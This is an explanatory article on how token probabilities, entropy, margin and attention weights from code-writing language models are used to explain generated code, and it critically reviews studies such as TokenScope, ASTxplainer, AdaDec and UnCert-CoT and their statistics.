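# Token probabilities, entropy and attention as explanations of code written by language models

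## What signals does a language model give off while it writes code?

A language model writes a program from left to right in small pieces called tokens, and at every step it computes a probability for each token that could come next. It also computes attention weights, which set how much each earlier token contributes to the current step. The model produces both as part of generating the code, so anyone who runs an open model can save them. To explain generated code, researchers use these signals to find places where several continuations were about equally likely, trace a line back to part of the prompt, or locate where a failing program went wrong. *TokenScope* (Esmaeili, 2026) presents a tool that records most of these quantities at each step, and *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* (2026) compares eight token-level uncertainty signals on seven code-writing models.

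To judge the value of these explanations, we need to know what each number measures, and that requires looking at how the model generates text.

### The generation loop

The models are decoder-only transformers, which process text in one direction and predict what follows. They use a fixed vocabulary of tokens. A token is a word, part of a word, an operator or a stretch of whitespace. The line `return total / n` takes perhaps four or five tokens, and its indentation takes one more.

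At each decoding step the network processes the prompt together with everything it has written so far and outputs one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. With $z_v$ for the logit of token $v$ at step $t$,

$$p_t(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u)}$$

The resulting probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. A decoding rule then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the next step starts from the longer prefix. Generation stops when the model produces a special end-of-text token or the text reaches a maximum length, according to *Lec 10*, Columbia University's lecture notes on text generation.

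Generation never revises earlier tokens. Once a token is in the prefix, every later distribution is conditioned on it, just as it is on the prompt. If the model writes a wrong loop bound at step 40, the probabilities at step 60 are for continuations of a program with that error, and they can be very high.

The decoding rule is separate from the network. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time, which does not guarantee the most probable program. Suppose the first token is X with probability 0.6 or Y with probability 0.4, and the best second token has probability 0.5 after X and 0.9 after Y. Greedy decoding takes X and ends with a pair of probability 0.30, although the best pair starting with Y has probability 0.36. Finding the most probable program means searching a space that grows exponentially with the length of the text, and in practice people rarely try. Greedy decoding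 should give the same output on every run, but according to Columbia University, small differences in floating-point arithmetic can still change the result in large distributed deployments.

Sampling instead draws the next token at random in proportion to its probability. Softmax gives every token some probability, including thousands that make no sense in context. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) identifies their combined probability as a likely reason plain sampling can produce incoherent text. Users therefore adjust the distribution before drawing from it.

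Temperature, written $\tau$ here, divides every logit before the softmax:

$$p_t(v;\tau) = \frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/\tau)}$$

A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution and one above 1 flattens it, but the ranking of the tokens stays the same. A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero, so many interfaces treat it as a request for greedy decoding. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Holtzman and colleagues (2019), who introduced top-p in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, observed that this set tends to range from one token to about a thousand. A fixed $k$ fits such a range badly. After `import numpy as`, one candidate is nearly always enough,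 whereas a new variable could have many reasonable names.

Raschka, in an online explainer of these settings, gives an example with five tokens whose probabilities are 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03. Top-k with $k = 3$ drops the last two and rescales the others to 0.556, 0.278 and 0.167. Top-p with $p = 0.80$ keeps the same three, because the first two add up to only 0.75. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results, which raises the first token to 0.734 and lowers the last to 0.003. The network's logits are the same in all of these cases. Libraries commonly apply temperature first, so it can also change how many tokens top-p keeps, but the order varies.

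### Six measures

Esmaeili defines six measures on these distributions. Write $y_t$ for the token that the decoding rule picked at step $t$.

Token probability is $p_t(y_t)$. Some tools, such as TokenScope, display it as a "confidence score". It doesn't show how the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens. If the value is 0.5, the other half could belong mostly to one alternative or be spread across many.

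Rank is the position of $y_t$ in a list of all tokens from most to least probable. It ignores how far apart the probabilities are, so a token with probability 0.99 and one with probability 0.05 can both have rank 1. Under greedy decoding, the rank is always 1 and carries no information.

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the token probability:

$$s_t = -\log p_t(y_t)$$

A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0 nats, one with probability 0.5 has 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has 4.61. Surprisal is the token probability on another scale, so it leaves out the same information. The logarithm is useful because the surprisals of a program's tokens add up to the negative logarithm of the whole program's probability.

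Margin is the gap between the two most probable tokens, $v_1$ and $v_2$:

$$m_t = p_t(v_1) - p_t(v_2)$$

Margin uses only the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. It doesn't depend on which token the decoding rule picked, which under sampling may be neither of them. Esmaeili describes margin as reflecting "local decisiveness rather than absolute correctness", and the same caution applies to the other five measures.

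Entropy takes in the whole distribution:

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v)$$

Entropy is the average surprisal over many draws from the distribution. It is 0 when one token has all the probability, and $\log n$ when $n$ tokens share it equally. *TRACE* (2026) records both measures at every step, surprisal for the token the model generated and entropy for the distribution it came from. Entropy does not depend on which token the model generated, or on whether the candidates differ in meaning. If a model splits its probability evenly between `total` and `result` as the name of a sum, the entropy is the same as for an even split between `+` and `-`. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) credits the general form of this objection to Kuhn and colleagues, who proposed semantic entropy in 2023 as a remedy. Their method generates several complete answers, groups them by meaning and computes the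 entropy over the groups, whereas ordinary entropy requires no extra generations.

Sequence perplexity condenses a whole program of $N$ tokens into one number, the exponential of the average surprisal:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=2}^{N} -\log p_t(y_t)\right)$$

The sum here starts at the second token, following Esmaeili, whose printed formula repeats the last token's index in every term, evidently a misprint. Perplexity does not show where in a function the improbable tokens are. A function with 100 counted tokens, of which 99 have probability 0.99 and one has 0.01, has a perplexity of 1.06. So does a function in which every token has probability 0.946, although it has no weak point. This is a serious loss for code, since one wrong operator is enough to break a program. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) makes the same criticism of average entropy, which dilutes the few tokens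 that may be decisive, and instead averages only the $K$ highest entropies in the program. This preserves the peaks, although a peak can still be on a token that does not matter.

### When the measures disagree

Suppose a model is writing a binary search and has reached `while lo`. In distribution A, the operators `<` and `<=` each have probability 0.5. Distribution B comes from a few lines earlier, where the model had to name a variable, and gives one name probability 0.5 and fifty others 0.01 each. The table gives the measures for these two invented distributions, first with the probabilities above and then at a temperature of 0.5.

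| | A | B | A, temperature 0.5 | B, temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a top token | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Surprisal of that token (nats) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.69 | 2.65 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.98 |

Surprisal is the same in the first two columns. B is much more uncertain than A by entropy, since B's spread equals that of about 14 equally likely tokens, compared with 2 for A. A is more uncertain by margin, because its top two tokens are equally likely while B has a clear favourite. If the sampler draws one of the fifty rare names in B, surprisal rises to 4.61, but entropy and margin do not change.

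Which step the model was most uncertain about therefore depends on the measure. Here margin points to the comparison operator, where a bug could well occur, and entropy points to a harmless choice of name. The opposite case is just as easy to construct. If two variable names are tied at one step and the model chooses among fifty different library functions at another, margin points to the name and entropy points to the function. The first example therefore doesn't show that margin is the better measure for code.

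The last two columns show that these values depend on whether a tool records them before or after the sampling settings are applied. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 does not change A, because its two candidates are equally likely, but it removes nearly all the probability from the tail of B. The entropy of B therefore falls from 2.65, which is above that of A, to 0.17, which is below it. With top-k at $k = 1$, every token that the model writes has probability 1, surprisal 0 and entropy 0 after the cut.

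Programs differ in whether they report probabilities from before or after the decoding settings are applied. vLLM, a program for running open models, by default returns log probabilities from the model's raw output, before temperature and penalties, but has a setting that returns them after all processing, including top-k and top-p. The documentation for Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used library for the same purpose, distinguishes "logits", the unprocessed values, from "scores", the processed ones. An answer in the forum thread *Obtain raw logits before decoding scaling is applied* shows how to save both in a single run. Esmaeili's definitions refer to the probability "assigned by the model" without specifying whether TokenScope reads it before or after the decoding settings are applied. The raw distribution is the better record of what the network computed, while the processed one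 gives the actual odds of drawing each token. Figures from two studies are comparable only if both used the same type of distribution.

Closed models may not expose these signals to users. According to an error message from OpenAI's interface, quoted by a user in the developer-forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, log probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". Attention weights are even harder to get from outside, which is one reason research on these signals relies so heavily on open models.

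### Attention weights

Attention weights are computed inside the network, before it outputs probabilities. A transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each position in the text and updates it at every layer. Each layer contains several attention heads. In a decoder-only model, a head working at a given position scores only that position and earlier ones, then turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. It uses these weights to average vectors derived from those positions, and the layer adds the combined output of its heads to the vector at the current position.

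An attention weight is the share that one position has in a head's weighted average. If a head at `return` gives a weight of 0.6 to the token `total` two lines up, 60 per cent of the weight in that head's average falls on that position. The other heads in the same layer have their own weights and may draw on different positions. In the first layer, each vector corresponds closely to a single token. From the second layer on, the vector at `total` also contains information from earlier tokens, so a weight refers to a position in the text and only loosely to the token there.

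Attention also produces far more numbers than entropy. For every generated token, Hugging Face's library returns one array of attention weights per layer, with a row for each head and a column for each position in the text. With 500 tokens of text so far, a model with 28 layers and 16 heads per layer would produce 224,000 weights for a single step, whereas entropy is one number. Any picture of "the attention" at a step therefore shows a selection or an average of these weights, and someone had to choose which layers and heads to include.

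TokenScope's summary, attention mass, shows how much such decisions can matter. For one head, it adds up the weights that a token receives from all tokens generated after it, then divides the sum by $N-1$, where $N$ is the length of the sequence. The divisor is the same for every token, but tokens near the end have fewer tokens after them, so they tend to score low regardless of what the code contains.

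### Three claims that a signal may support

Explanations of generated code slide easily between claims that need different evidence.

The first claim is that the model was unsure at a step. "Unsure" here means that the probability was spread over several tokens instead of concentrated on one, and it does not imply an inner state of doubt. Researchers can settle this claim directly by choosing a measure (entropy, margin or surprisal), choosing the raw or processed distribution, and reading off the value. To test the separate question of whether uncertain steps tend to occur in wrong programs, they use statistics such as AUROC (how well a score ranks correct items above incorrect ones) and calibration (how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies).

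If some piece of context, such as a docstring, influenced the model's choice of token, then changing it would have changed the probability distribution at that step. The direct test is to change the context and run the step again. The model's uncertainty doesn't measure this influence. When a model closes a bracket, the probability of the closing bracket may be close to 1 and the entropy close to 0, even though the choice depends entirely on the opening bracket earlier in the line. Esmaeili reads attention mass as a measure of how much a token "continues to influence later decoding decisions". But an attention weight is a token's share in an average inside one head, and how well it indicates the effect of changing the context has to be tested empirically.

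To show that a token choice decided the outcome, one has to replace the token, let the model continue from there, preferably many times, and see whether the finished programs differ. In the binary search above, the model may follow `<` with `hi = mid` and a final check after the loop, and follow `<=` with `hi = mid - 1`. Both versions can be correct, in which case the choice did not affect whether the code works, even though the model was evenly split. Conversely, if a model puts a probability of 0.98 on the wrong operator and the rest on the right one, the entropy is about 0.1 nats and the display highlights nothing, even though that token breaks the program.

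Some experimental evidence supports distinguishing how uncertain a model is at a token from how much that token affects whether the code is correct. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal states whether its finished code was correct. It also tests a classifier given only the states at high-entropy tokens, on the theory that the critical moments would be there. It concludes that high entropy alone is not a sufficient proxy for the positions critical to correctness, and that low-entropy stretches can carry signals that the prediction needs. This evidence is indirect, because a state that helps predict failure may not be where the failure began, but it counts against using high entropy alone to identify the decisions that mattered.

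### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can also mislead when every number in it is correct. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an interpretation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They give the example of a system with an added component that learns from human-written justifications to write one for each decision. These justifications will read well, but nothing ensures that they reflect how the model made the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg call it dangerous to confuse the two properties, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful interpretation may be the worst case when it has legal consequences.

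A model's internal process can't be observed directly, so researchers can't directly check whether an explanation is faithful to it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that they use proxies instead, which rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary across tasks and models.

For code, the problem is usually the explanation that someone attaches to a signal. A programmer looking at distribution A might write, "The model wavered between `<` and `<=` because the prompt does not say whether the upper bound is inclusive." The first half accurately describes the margin. The second half claims that the prompt's omission caused the split, and the margin is no evidence for that. The explanation would sound just as reasonable if the model split its probability evenly at this point whatever the prompt said. One way to test it is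 to state in the prompt whether the bound is inclusive and measure the split again.

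## Where in a program is the model uncertain, and why?

Per-token entropies are hard to relate to a program because programmers think in names, conditions, lines and loops, and a tokenizer splits text without regard to these. A name such as `binary_search` may take three tokens, and a closing bracket, a colon and the line break after it may share one. To claim that a model was uncertain about a loop condition, one must first decide which tokens belong to the condition and how to combine their entropies.

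### Attaching tokens to the syntax tree

Esmaeili's tool, TokenScope, uses Tree-sitter, a library that parses source code into a syntax tree of nested expressions, statements and blocks. TokenScope can match a token to any node whose text it overlaps, even partly. When several nodes qualify, it picks the one ranked highest in a fixed order of importance, which places identifiers above delimiters. If the tokenizer has a single token for `(x`, an opening bracket plus a name, TokenScope therefore labels it as a name. If the model had split its probability between `(x` and `[x`, the uncertainty would be about the bracket, but the display would attribute it to the name.

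The user can view the results by token, expression (such as a function call or a comparison), statement, line, or block (such as a loop or a function body). Larger units are easier to read, but averaging over a line can hide a single improbable token, just as perplexity does over a whole program.

TokenScope parses only Python, and its parser may fail on unfinished or syntactically invalid code, which is sometimes the code a user most wants to inspect. In practice, the tool also needs an open model. The paper demonstrates it on a small sorting function, but doesn't test any hypothesis about where uncertainty falls or whether the display helps anyone.

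*Evaluating and Explaining Large Language Models for Code Using Syntactic Structures* (Palacio, Velasco and colleagues, 2023) is an earlier study that measured where in a program uncertainty falls. It compared 12 open models with between 110 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Its method, ASTxplainer, matches each node of the syntax tree with all the tokens inside that node's text, so one token counts towards its own leaf and every node above it. The node's score is the median probability of its tokens. Using the median instead of the mean can change the score considerably. In the paper's illustration, the five parts of a parameter list have probabilities 0.07, 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The illustration gives their mean, 0.23, but the median is 0.10.

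Palacio and colleagues collected about 50,000 Python snippets from GitHub commits made in 2022, after the models' training data ends, and recorded the probability that each model gave to each token the human programmer had written. The scores therefore measure how well a model predicts other people's code, not code it wrote itself. The table shows some scores for the weakest and strongest of the 12 models.

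| Category | GPT-Neo, 125M | CodeGen-mono, 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers and strings | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Data types | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Decisions (such as `if`) | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Loops | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Scope (such as closing brackets) | 0.51 | 0.94 |

Identifiers and strings rank last for all 12 models, though they tie with data types for one model. Palacio and colleagues suggest that these tokens need more context. That may be part of the reason, but programmers can also give a new variable almost any name, so no amount of context would make the name fully predictable. The category does not separate new names from later uses of existing ones, where writing `lo` instead of `hi` is a bug.

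Palacio and colleagues also report that confidence in identifiers has a "causal effect" of −2.89 on the strongest model's loss, after controlling for code length and three other features. I would not read much causation into this figure. The loss is the average surprisal of the same tokens, so higher confidence in identifiers lowers it by definition.

They also asked developers to rate different displays of the probabilities, but did not ask them to find a bug. Of those who saw a flat sequence of tokens, 57 per cent found it useful, compared with 50 per cent for a complete syntax tree and 43 per cent for a partial one. The percentages are consistent with groups of six or seven people, so one person's answer could reverse the order.

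### The beginning of the line

The model's uncertainty depends on position as well as syntax. In *Hot or Cold?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) ran CodeGen-2B over the reference solutions of three sets of Python problems and ranked every token by its surprisal within its own program, from 0 to 100 (most surprising). The first token of a line had an average rank of 69 to 73, depending on the problem set, and the first token of an indented block averaged 80 to 83.

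They attribute the uncertainty at the start of a line to the choice of control structure. The first word determines whether the statement is a loop, a condition, an assignment or a return, and the grammar then narrows what can follow. For example, after `for`, Python requires a variable and then `in`.

Most of the hardest tokens come later in the line than the first position. Among tokens in the top tenth by difficulty, 23 to 28 per cent came first in their line. That is more than first tokens' share of all tokens, since most lines contain many tokens, but a tool that checks only first tokens misses about three quarters of the hardest ones.

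In *EARL*, Shi and Gao (2025) found a similar concentration in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. They measured entropy over more than 210,000 tokens generated by a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek code model that they had fine-tuned for the task. More than 80 per cent of the tokens had an entropy below 0.15, and a small minority exceeded 0.6. Entropy was low for module headers, port lists and whitespace, and high for words that control behaviour or timing, such as `if`, `always` and `posedge`, which makes a circuit respond when a signal rises. Because entropy is measured at each step, the same word can differ from place to place; `begin`, for example, can be nearly certain in one place and uncertain in another.

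Shi and Gao conclude that the high values reflect "genuine semantic uncertainty rather than lexical variability". Their ranking can't quite establish that, because it excludes tokens that occur fewer than ten times, including many names used in only one circuit. Names were the least predictable category in Palacio and colleagues' study.

### Drift points

None of this shows whether models make their mistakes at uncertain steps. To investigate this, He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaDec*, ran DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct with greedy decoding on the 164 short Python problems of the HumanEval benchmark and examined the programs that failed their tests. In several of these programs, the code began well until the model chose a wrong token at a step where the right one ranked second or third. They call such a step a drift point.

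To find these steps, they parsed each failing program and its reference solution, removed identifiers and comments from both trees, and compared the trees node by node. A script flagged a line when, for example, one tree had an `if` where the other had a `for`, a comparison operator differed, or a loop or block had different boundaries. A human annotator then confirmed or rejected the line and marked the exact token. Annotators had to ignore differences in wording, mark the earliest divergence, and accept valid alternative implementations unless the meaning fundamentally changed. In one case, the model wrote `if shift > len(s):` where the reference had `if shift >= len(digits):`. The drift point is the operator, and the different variable name doesn't count.

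This produced 46 drift points in 46 programs, which He and colleagues compared with the other 2,889 steps in the same programs.

| Entropy (nats) | Drift points | Other steps |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.26 | 0.03 |
| Mean | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| Middle half of the values | 0.63 to 2.01 | 0.003 to 0.34 |

The difference is large, but some of it probably comes from position. Forty of the 46 drift points (87 per cent) were at the start of a line, where tokens are harder to predict in any program, whereas the other steps include every bracket and colon that the syntax forces. Comparing drift points with other line starts would show how much of the gap is specific to errors, but He and colleagues don't report that comparison.

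The labelling also misses whole classes of bug. With identifiers removed, a program that calls `min` instead of `max`, or updates the wrong variable, has the same tree as the correct program. These errors produce no drift point, so we can't tell from the study whether entropy was high when the model made them. The study also leaves out programs that passed, though the model may have been just as uncertain where such a program departed from the reference.

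Even a correctly labelled divergence may not be the mistake. He et al. illustrate an irreversible error with a function that inserts a delimiter between the elements of a list. After the code handles the empty list, one continuation builds the result in a loop and is correct. The other starts with `if len(numbers) == 1:`, continues recursively, and fails. The structures diverge at this `if`, but a correct recursive solution can start with the same condition. The mistake is in the next line, which returns the single element with a delimiter after it.

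In a second analysis, covering more models, He et al. fed reference solutions to nine models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, one token at a time, and recorded the entropy and the rank of the reference token at each step. The Spearman correlation between the two, which is 0 for unrelated orderings and 1 for identical ones, ranged from 0.46 to 0.52. The reference token therefore tends to rank lower at steps where the model is more uncertain. This would happen even with a faultless model, because when three names are equally good, the one in the reference solution will often be ranked second or third.

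It is also unclear which code these correlations describe. The paper attributes them to HumanEval, but reports 180,879 steps for the DeepSeek models, which is over a thousand for each short function. That is almost exactly the number it gives for BigCodeBench, another benchmark that He and colleagues used for training.

### How many alarms would be false

A median of 1.26 against 0.03 suggests a good alarm, until one counts how many ordinary steps there are. Suppose a tool flags every step with an entropy above 1.26. By the definition of a median it catches half of the drift points, 23 of them. Now suppose, for illustration, that 7 per cent of the ordinary steps also exceed this value. Seven per cent of 2,889 is about 200, so roughly one flag in ten marks a drift point:

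$$\frac{23}{23 + 202} \approx 0.10$$

In an average program from this set, with 64 steps, the tool would raise four or five false alarms and find the drift point half the time.

The 7 per cent is an assumption, but the true share must be below 25 per cent, because the published figures put a quarter of ordinary steps above an entropy of 0.34 and fewer exceed 1.26. If the share were 3 per cent, about one flag in five would be right, and if it were 10 per cent, about one in fourteen. All these figures are for programs known to have failed. Including programs that passed would add false alarms but no correct flags.

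An uncertainty signal that raises too many false alarms for a programmer can still be useful to a decoder. A programmer who checks ten places to find one mistake will soon stop looking, but a decoder can check each flagged step in a fraction of a second, so nine false alarms in ten are tolerable if the checks seldom make the code worse.

### Pausing at uncertain steps

AdaDec, the decoding method that He and colleagues built on these findings, computes the entropy at each step and compares it with a threshold. It takes the most probable token as usual unless the entropy exceeds the threshold. In that case, it takes the three most probable tokens as candidates and extends each one greedily by up to five more tokens. It then averages the log probabilities over each candidate and its continuation, and keeps the candidate with the highest average. AdaDec can therefore choose the second-ranked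 token over the first if the tokens that follow it are sufficiently more probable.

Each model gets its own threshold. To set it, He and colleagues ran the model through reference solutions from BigCodeBench and noted, at every step, whether the reference token was the model's first choice. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of this from entropy alone:

$$P(\text{first choice}\mid H) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 H)}}$$

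They then chose the probability cut-off $p^*$ that classified the most steps correctly on validation data, and solved for the entropy at which the curve crosses it:

$$\tau = \frac{\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} - \beta_0}{\beta_1}$$

The thresholds range from 0.62 nats for Qwen3-1.7B to 1.32 for Qwen3-0.6B, two models of the same family. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B the threshold is 1.13, and the classifier is right at 91 per cent of steps. That is only slightly better than a classifier that never flags a step, which would be right about 89 per cent of the time because the reference token was the model's first choice that often. The precision and recall in the paper imply that the threshold catches a little over a third of the steps at which the reference token was not first. The AUROC of 0.93 is more impressive, but it measures how well entropy predicts agreement with one reference solution, and a token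 can differ from the reference without being an error.

He and colleagues tested the nine models on three benchmarks: HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which are sets of short Python functions with stricter tests, and DevEval, whose tasks come from whole code repositories. AdaDec paused at an average of 6.75 per cent of steps, with a range of 0.85 to 12.17 per cent. Pass@1, the share of problems for which the first program passes every test, rose in all 27 combinations of model and benchmark. The average gains over greedy decoding on the three benchmarks were 3.6, 7.6 and 4.5 percentage points, respectively.

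The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, gained the most, solving 30.4 per cent of the MBPP+ problems with AdaDec and 9.5 per cent with greedy decoding. AdaDec also cut its time per problem from 5.9 seconds to 3.9, despite the extra computation. He and colleagues explain similar speed-ups on HumanEval+ by the model no longer getting stuck in repetitive or rambling output. If that also happened here, much of the 20.9-point gain comes from preventing such output and has little to do with wrong choices in program logic. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the model used in the drift-point study, the gain on HumanEval+ was 2.4 points, or a net four problems, when greedy decoding had failed 47.

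AdaDec's success shows at least that when the distribution is spread out, a short look ahead often finds a better token than the first-ranked one. It is less clear whether the method works because it uses entropy to choose where to look ahead. Beam search, which keeps the three most probable partial programs at every step, gained less on average, although it did better than AdaDec in seven of the 27 combinations, including DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on HumanEval+. But beam search also scores its candidates differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing steps by entropy.

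AdaDec was not compared with a version that pauses equally often at other steps. Random steps would be too weak a control. Where the first choice has probability 0.99, an alternative with probability 0.005 starts about 0.9 nats behind, even after the difference is averaged over six tokens, so reranking would almost never change anything. Line starts chosen at random, regardless of entropy, would be a harder test because most drift points occur there.

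The threshold experiments don't settle it either. With DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B on HumanEval+, greedy decoding solved 102 problems. AdaDec solved between 103 and 107 at every threshold tried, with pause rates from under 1 per cent to nearly 8 per cent. The learned threshold was among the best, but all the results, including greedy decoding's, were within five problems of each other.

#### Other uses of the same signal

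Zhu and colleagues expected block starts to be hard, so AdapT, the method they proposed in 2023 after their study of line starts, raises the temperature for the first token of each block and lowers it everywhere else. It does not measure uncertainty while decoding. AdapT helps when a user can generate many programs and keep one that works. With CodeGeeX-13B, the share of HumanEval problems solved in at least one of 15 attempts rose from 36.0 to 40.9 per cent. With a single attempt, AdapT did about as well as greedy decoding, but at settings that made it nearly greedy, with a temperature of at most 0.3 at block starts and, in most cases, 0.01 elsewhere.

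*Uncertainty-Guided Chain-of-Thought for Code Generation with LLMs* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes UnCert-CoT, a method that measures uncertainty only once per line, using the entropy or the margin at the first token after the indentation. If the model is uncertain, it samples five versions of the line, each preceded by reasoning, and the method keeps the version whose code has the largest average margin. In Python, indentation determines whether a block continues or ends, so this check comes just after the model has made an important choice.

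The paper's headline improvements with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Base are relative gains over the baseline of 3.5 per cent on HumanEval and 6.1 per cent on MHPP, a harder set of 210 problems. Each amounts to about three more problems solved, though the paper prints two different baselines for MHPP, and the lower one would make that gain six. When the threshold was very low, the model reasoned before nearly every line and did worse than with no reasoning. UnCert-CoT divides entropy by its maximum, so for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens its harmful range, below 0.1, corresponds to thresholds below about 1 nat. AdaDec's learned threshold for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B is also about 1 nat, and there the intervention helped. The models and positions differ, but how uncertain a step must be for an intervention to help seems to depend on the intervention.

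Shi and Gao applied the idea to training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates programs, automatic checks score them, and an update makes the tokens of the better programs more probable. Their method, EARL, restricts this update to the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy in each program. On the machine-written part of VerilogEval, a benchmark of circuit descriptions, the trained model solved 72.9 per cent of problems at the first attempt, against 72.7 per cent when the update covered all tokens. The difference was larger on a set of 29 design tasks, where the model solved 68.9 per cent within five attempts, against 62.0 per cent, a difference of two designs. Updating the top 40 per cent of tokens gave worse results on VerilogEval than updating the top 20 per cent or all of them. If the model learned mostly from high-entropy tokens, one would expect the results to change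 more smoothly with the share of tokens updated.

### Why the probability spreads

A model can be uncertain at a step for unrelated reasons. One is that it has to choose a name. A function that adds up prices may begin with `total = 0`, `result = 0` or `price_sum = 0`, and the program computes the same thing with any of them. The entropy is high when the name first appears and usually drops afterwards, because the rest of the function has to use the same name. This is a likely reason why identifiers scored so low in ASTxplainer, and a display that highlights entropy will highlight names no matter how good the program is.

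Sometimes the task has several valid implementations. To add up the squares of a list, a model can write `return sum(x * x for x in xs)`, or `total = 0` followed by a loop. The candidates `return` and `total` lead to programs with different syntax trees, and both are correct. This kind of choice tends to fall at the start of a line because that is where a new statement begins. He and colleagues needed human annotators because comparing syntax trees can show that two programs differ, but not that both work.

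A vague request can produce the same split. Suppose the prompt asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list, and the model has written `return list(`. Continuing with `set` gives `list(set(xs))`, which doesn't preserve the order of the elements, while continuing with `dict` gives `list(dict.fromkeys(xs))`, which does. Both satisfy the request, but the user may well care which one they get, and even a better model couldn't tell from this prompt which one they want. If the vagueness of the request explains the split, adding "keep the original order" should move the probability to `dict`.

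A model can also be uncertain because it lacks knowledge. For example, a company might have an in-house accounting module called `ledger` that never appeared in the model's training data. After `ledger.` the model might divide its probability among `add`, `post` and `record`, even though only one of these functions exists. Describing the task in more detail wouldn't resolve the uncertainty, but pasting the module's documentation into the prompt should. Entropy can also be low when the model lacks knowledge. If a library has renamed a function since the model was trained, the model may give the old name a probability of 0.98.

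Entropy alone can't tell these cases apart, and none of the studies above sorts its uncertain steps by cause, so we don't know what share of them come from names, from open design choices, from the prompt or from ignorance. Nor are the causes exclusive. Entropy has a property that makes it possible to separate a mixture, at least in principle. If we sort the candidate tokens into groups $g$, then

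$$H = H(\text{groups}) + \sum_g P(g)\,H(\text{tokens within } g)$$

In a case study by He and colleagues, the task is to check whether all the keys of a dictionary are lower-case strings or all are upper-case strings. After `keys = dict.keys()`, the entropy was 2.20 nats and the three leading candidates for the next token were `if`, `all` and `lower`. Greedy decoding produced a line starting `all_lower =` and a program that crashes when a key is an integer. AdaDec chose `if` and produced a working program that first checks the type of every key.

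The candidates `all` and `lower` probably both begin the name of a variable, for much the same program, while `if` begins a different one. If their probabilities were 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, with no other tokens possible, the total entropy would be 1.09 nats. The choice between the two kinds of program would account for 0.67 of it, and the choice of name for the other 0.42. Someone has to group the candidates, though, either by reading the code or by letting the model continue from each candidate and running the results. The grouping can also be wrong, because `if` might just as well have begun a version without the type check, which would crash on the same integer key.

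## Does high uncertainty mean that the program is wrong?

A separate entropy for every token is too much detail for a programmer deciding whether to accept a generated function. A single score for the whole function would help, provided that broken functions tend to score worse. Researchers compute such scores from the token signals, run the programs against tests, and check how often the failing programs have the worse scores.

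### From many tokens to one score

The obvious choice is the mean over all tokens. The mean can be of the entropies or of the log probabilities, which gives the length-normalised likelihood, the inverse of perplexity. Both averages dilute a few uncertain tokens, just as perplexity does. Take a program of 200 tokens, of which 195 have an entropy of 0.03 nats and five have 1.5:

$$\frac{195 \times 0.03 + 5 \times 1.5}{200} \approx 0.067$$

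A program with an entropy of 0.067 at every token has the same mean, although one candidate token had nearly all the probability at each step.

The alternative is to keep only the extremes. Minimum token probability scores a program by its least probable token, and maximum entropy by its most uncertain step. Top-K entropy, the score from *Code Is More Than Text*, averages the $K$ highest entropies, $H_{(1)}$ to $H_{(K)}$:

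$$U = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} H_{(i)}$$

With $K = 5$, the two programs above score 1.5 and 0.067. With $K = 1$, one harmless peak can determine the score. In the paper's experiments, the ranking of programs improved as $K$ rose to 5 and then levelled off.

Unlike the mean, extremes depend on program length. If every token had a 1 per cent chance of an entropy above 1.5, independently of the others, 39 per cent of 50-token programs would contain such a token, compared with 98 per cent of 400-token programs. Long programs are often written for hard problems, which models fail more often, so a score based on extremes could predict failure partly by measuring length. *Code Is More Than Text* does not include program length among its baselines, so it is hard to tell how much of its result is due to length.

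### Ranking and calibration

AUROC is the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect program in which the correct one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. A score unrelated to correctness gets about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. An AUROC of 0.73 means that about a quarter of the pairs are in the wrong order.

Calibration is about whether the numbers mean what they appear to mean. Of all the programs with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 per cent should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the $N$ programs into bins by confidence, normally ten, and takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct programs. It then averages the gaps, weighted by the number of programs $n_b$ in each bin:

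$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

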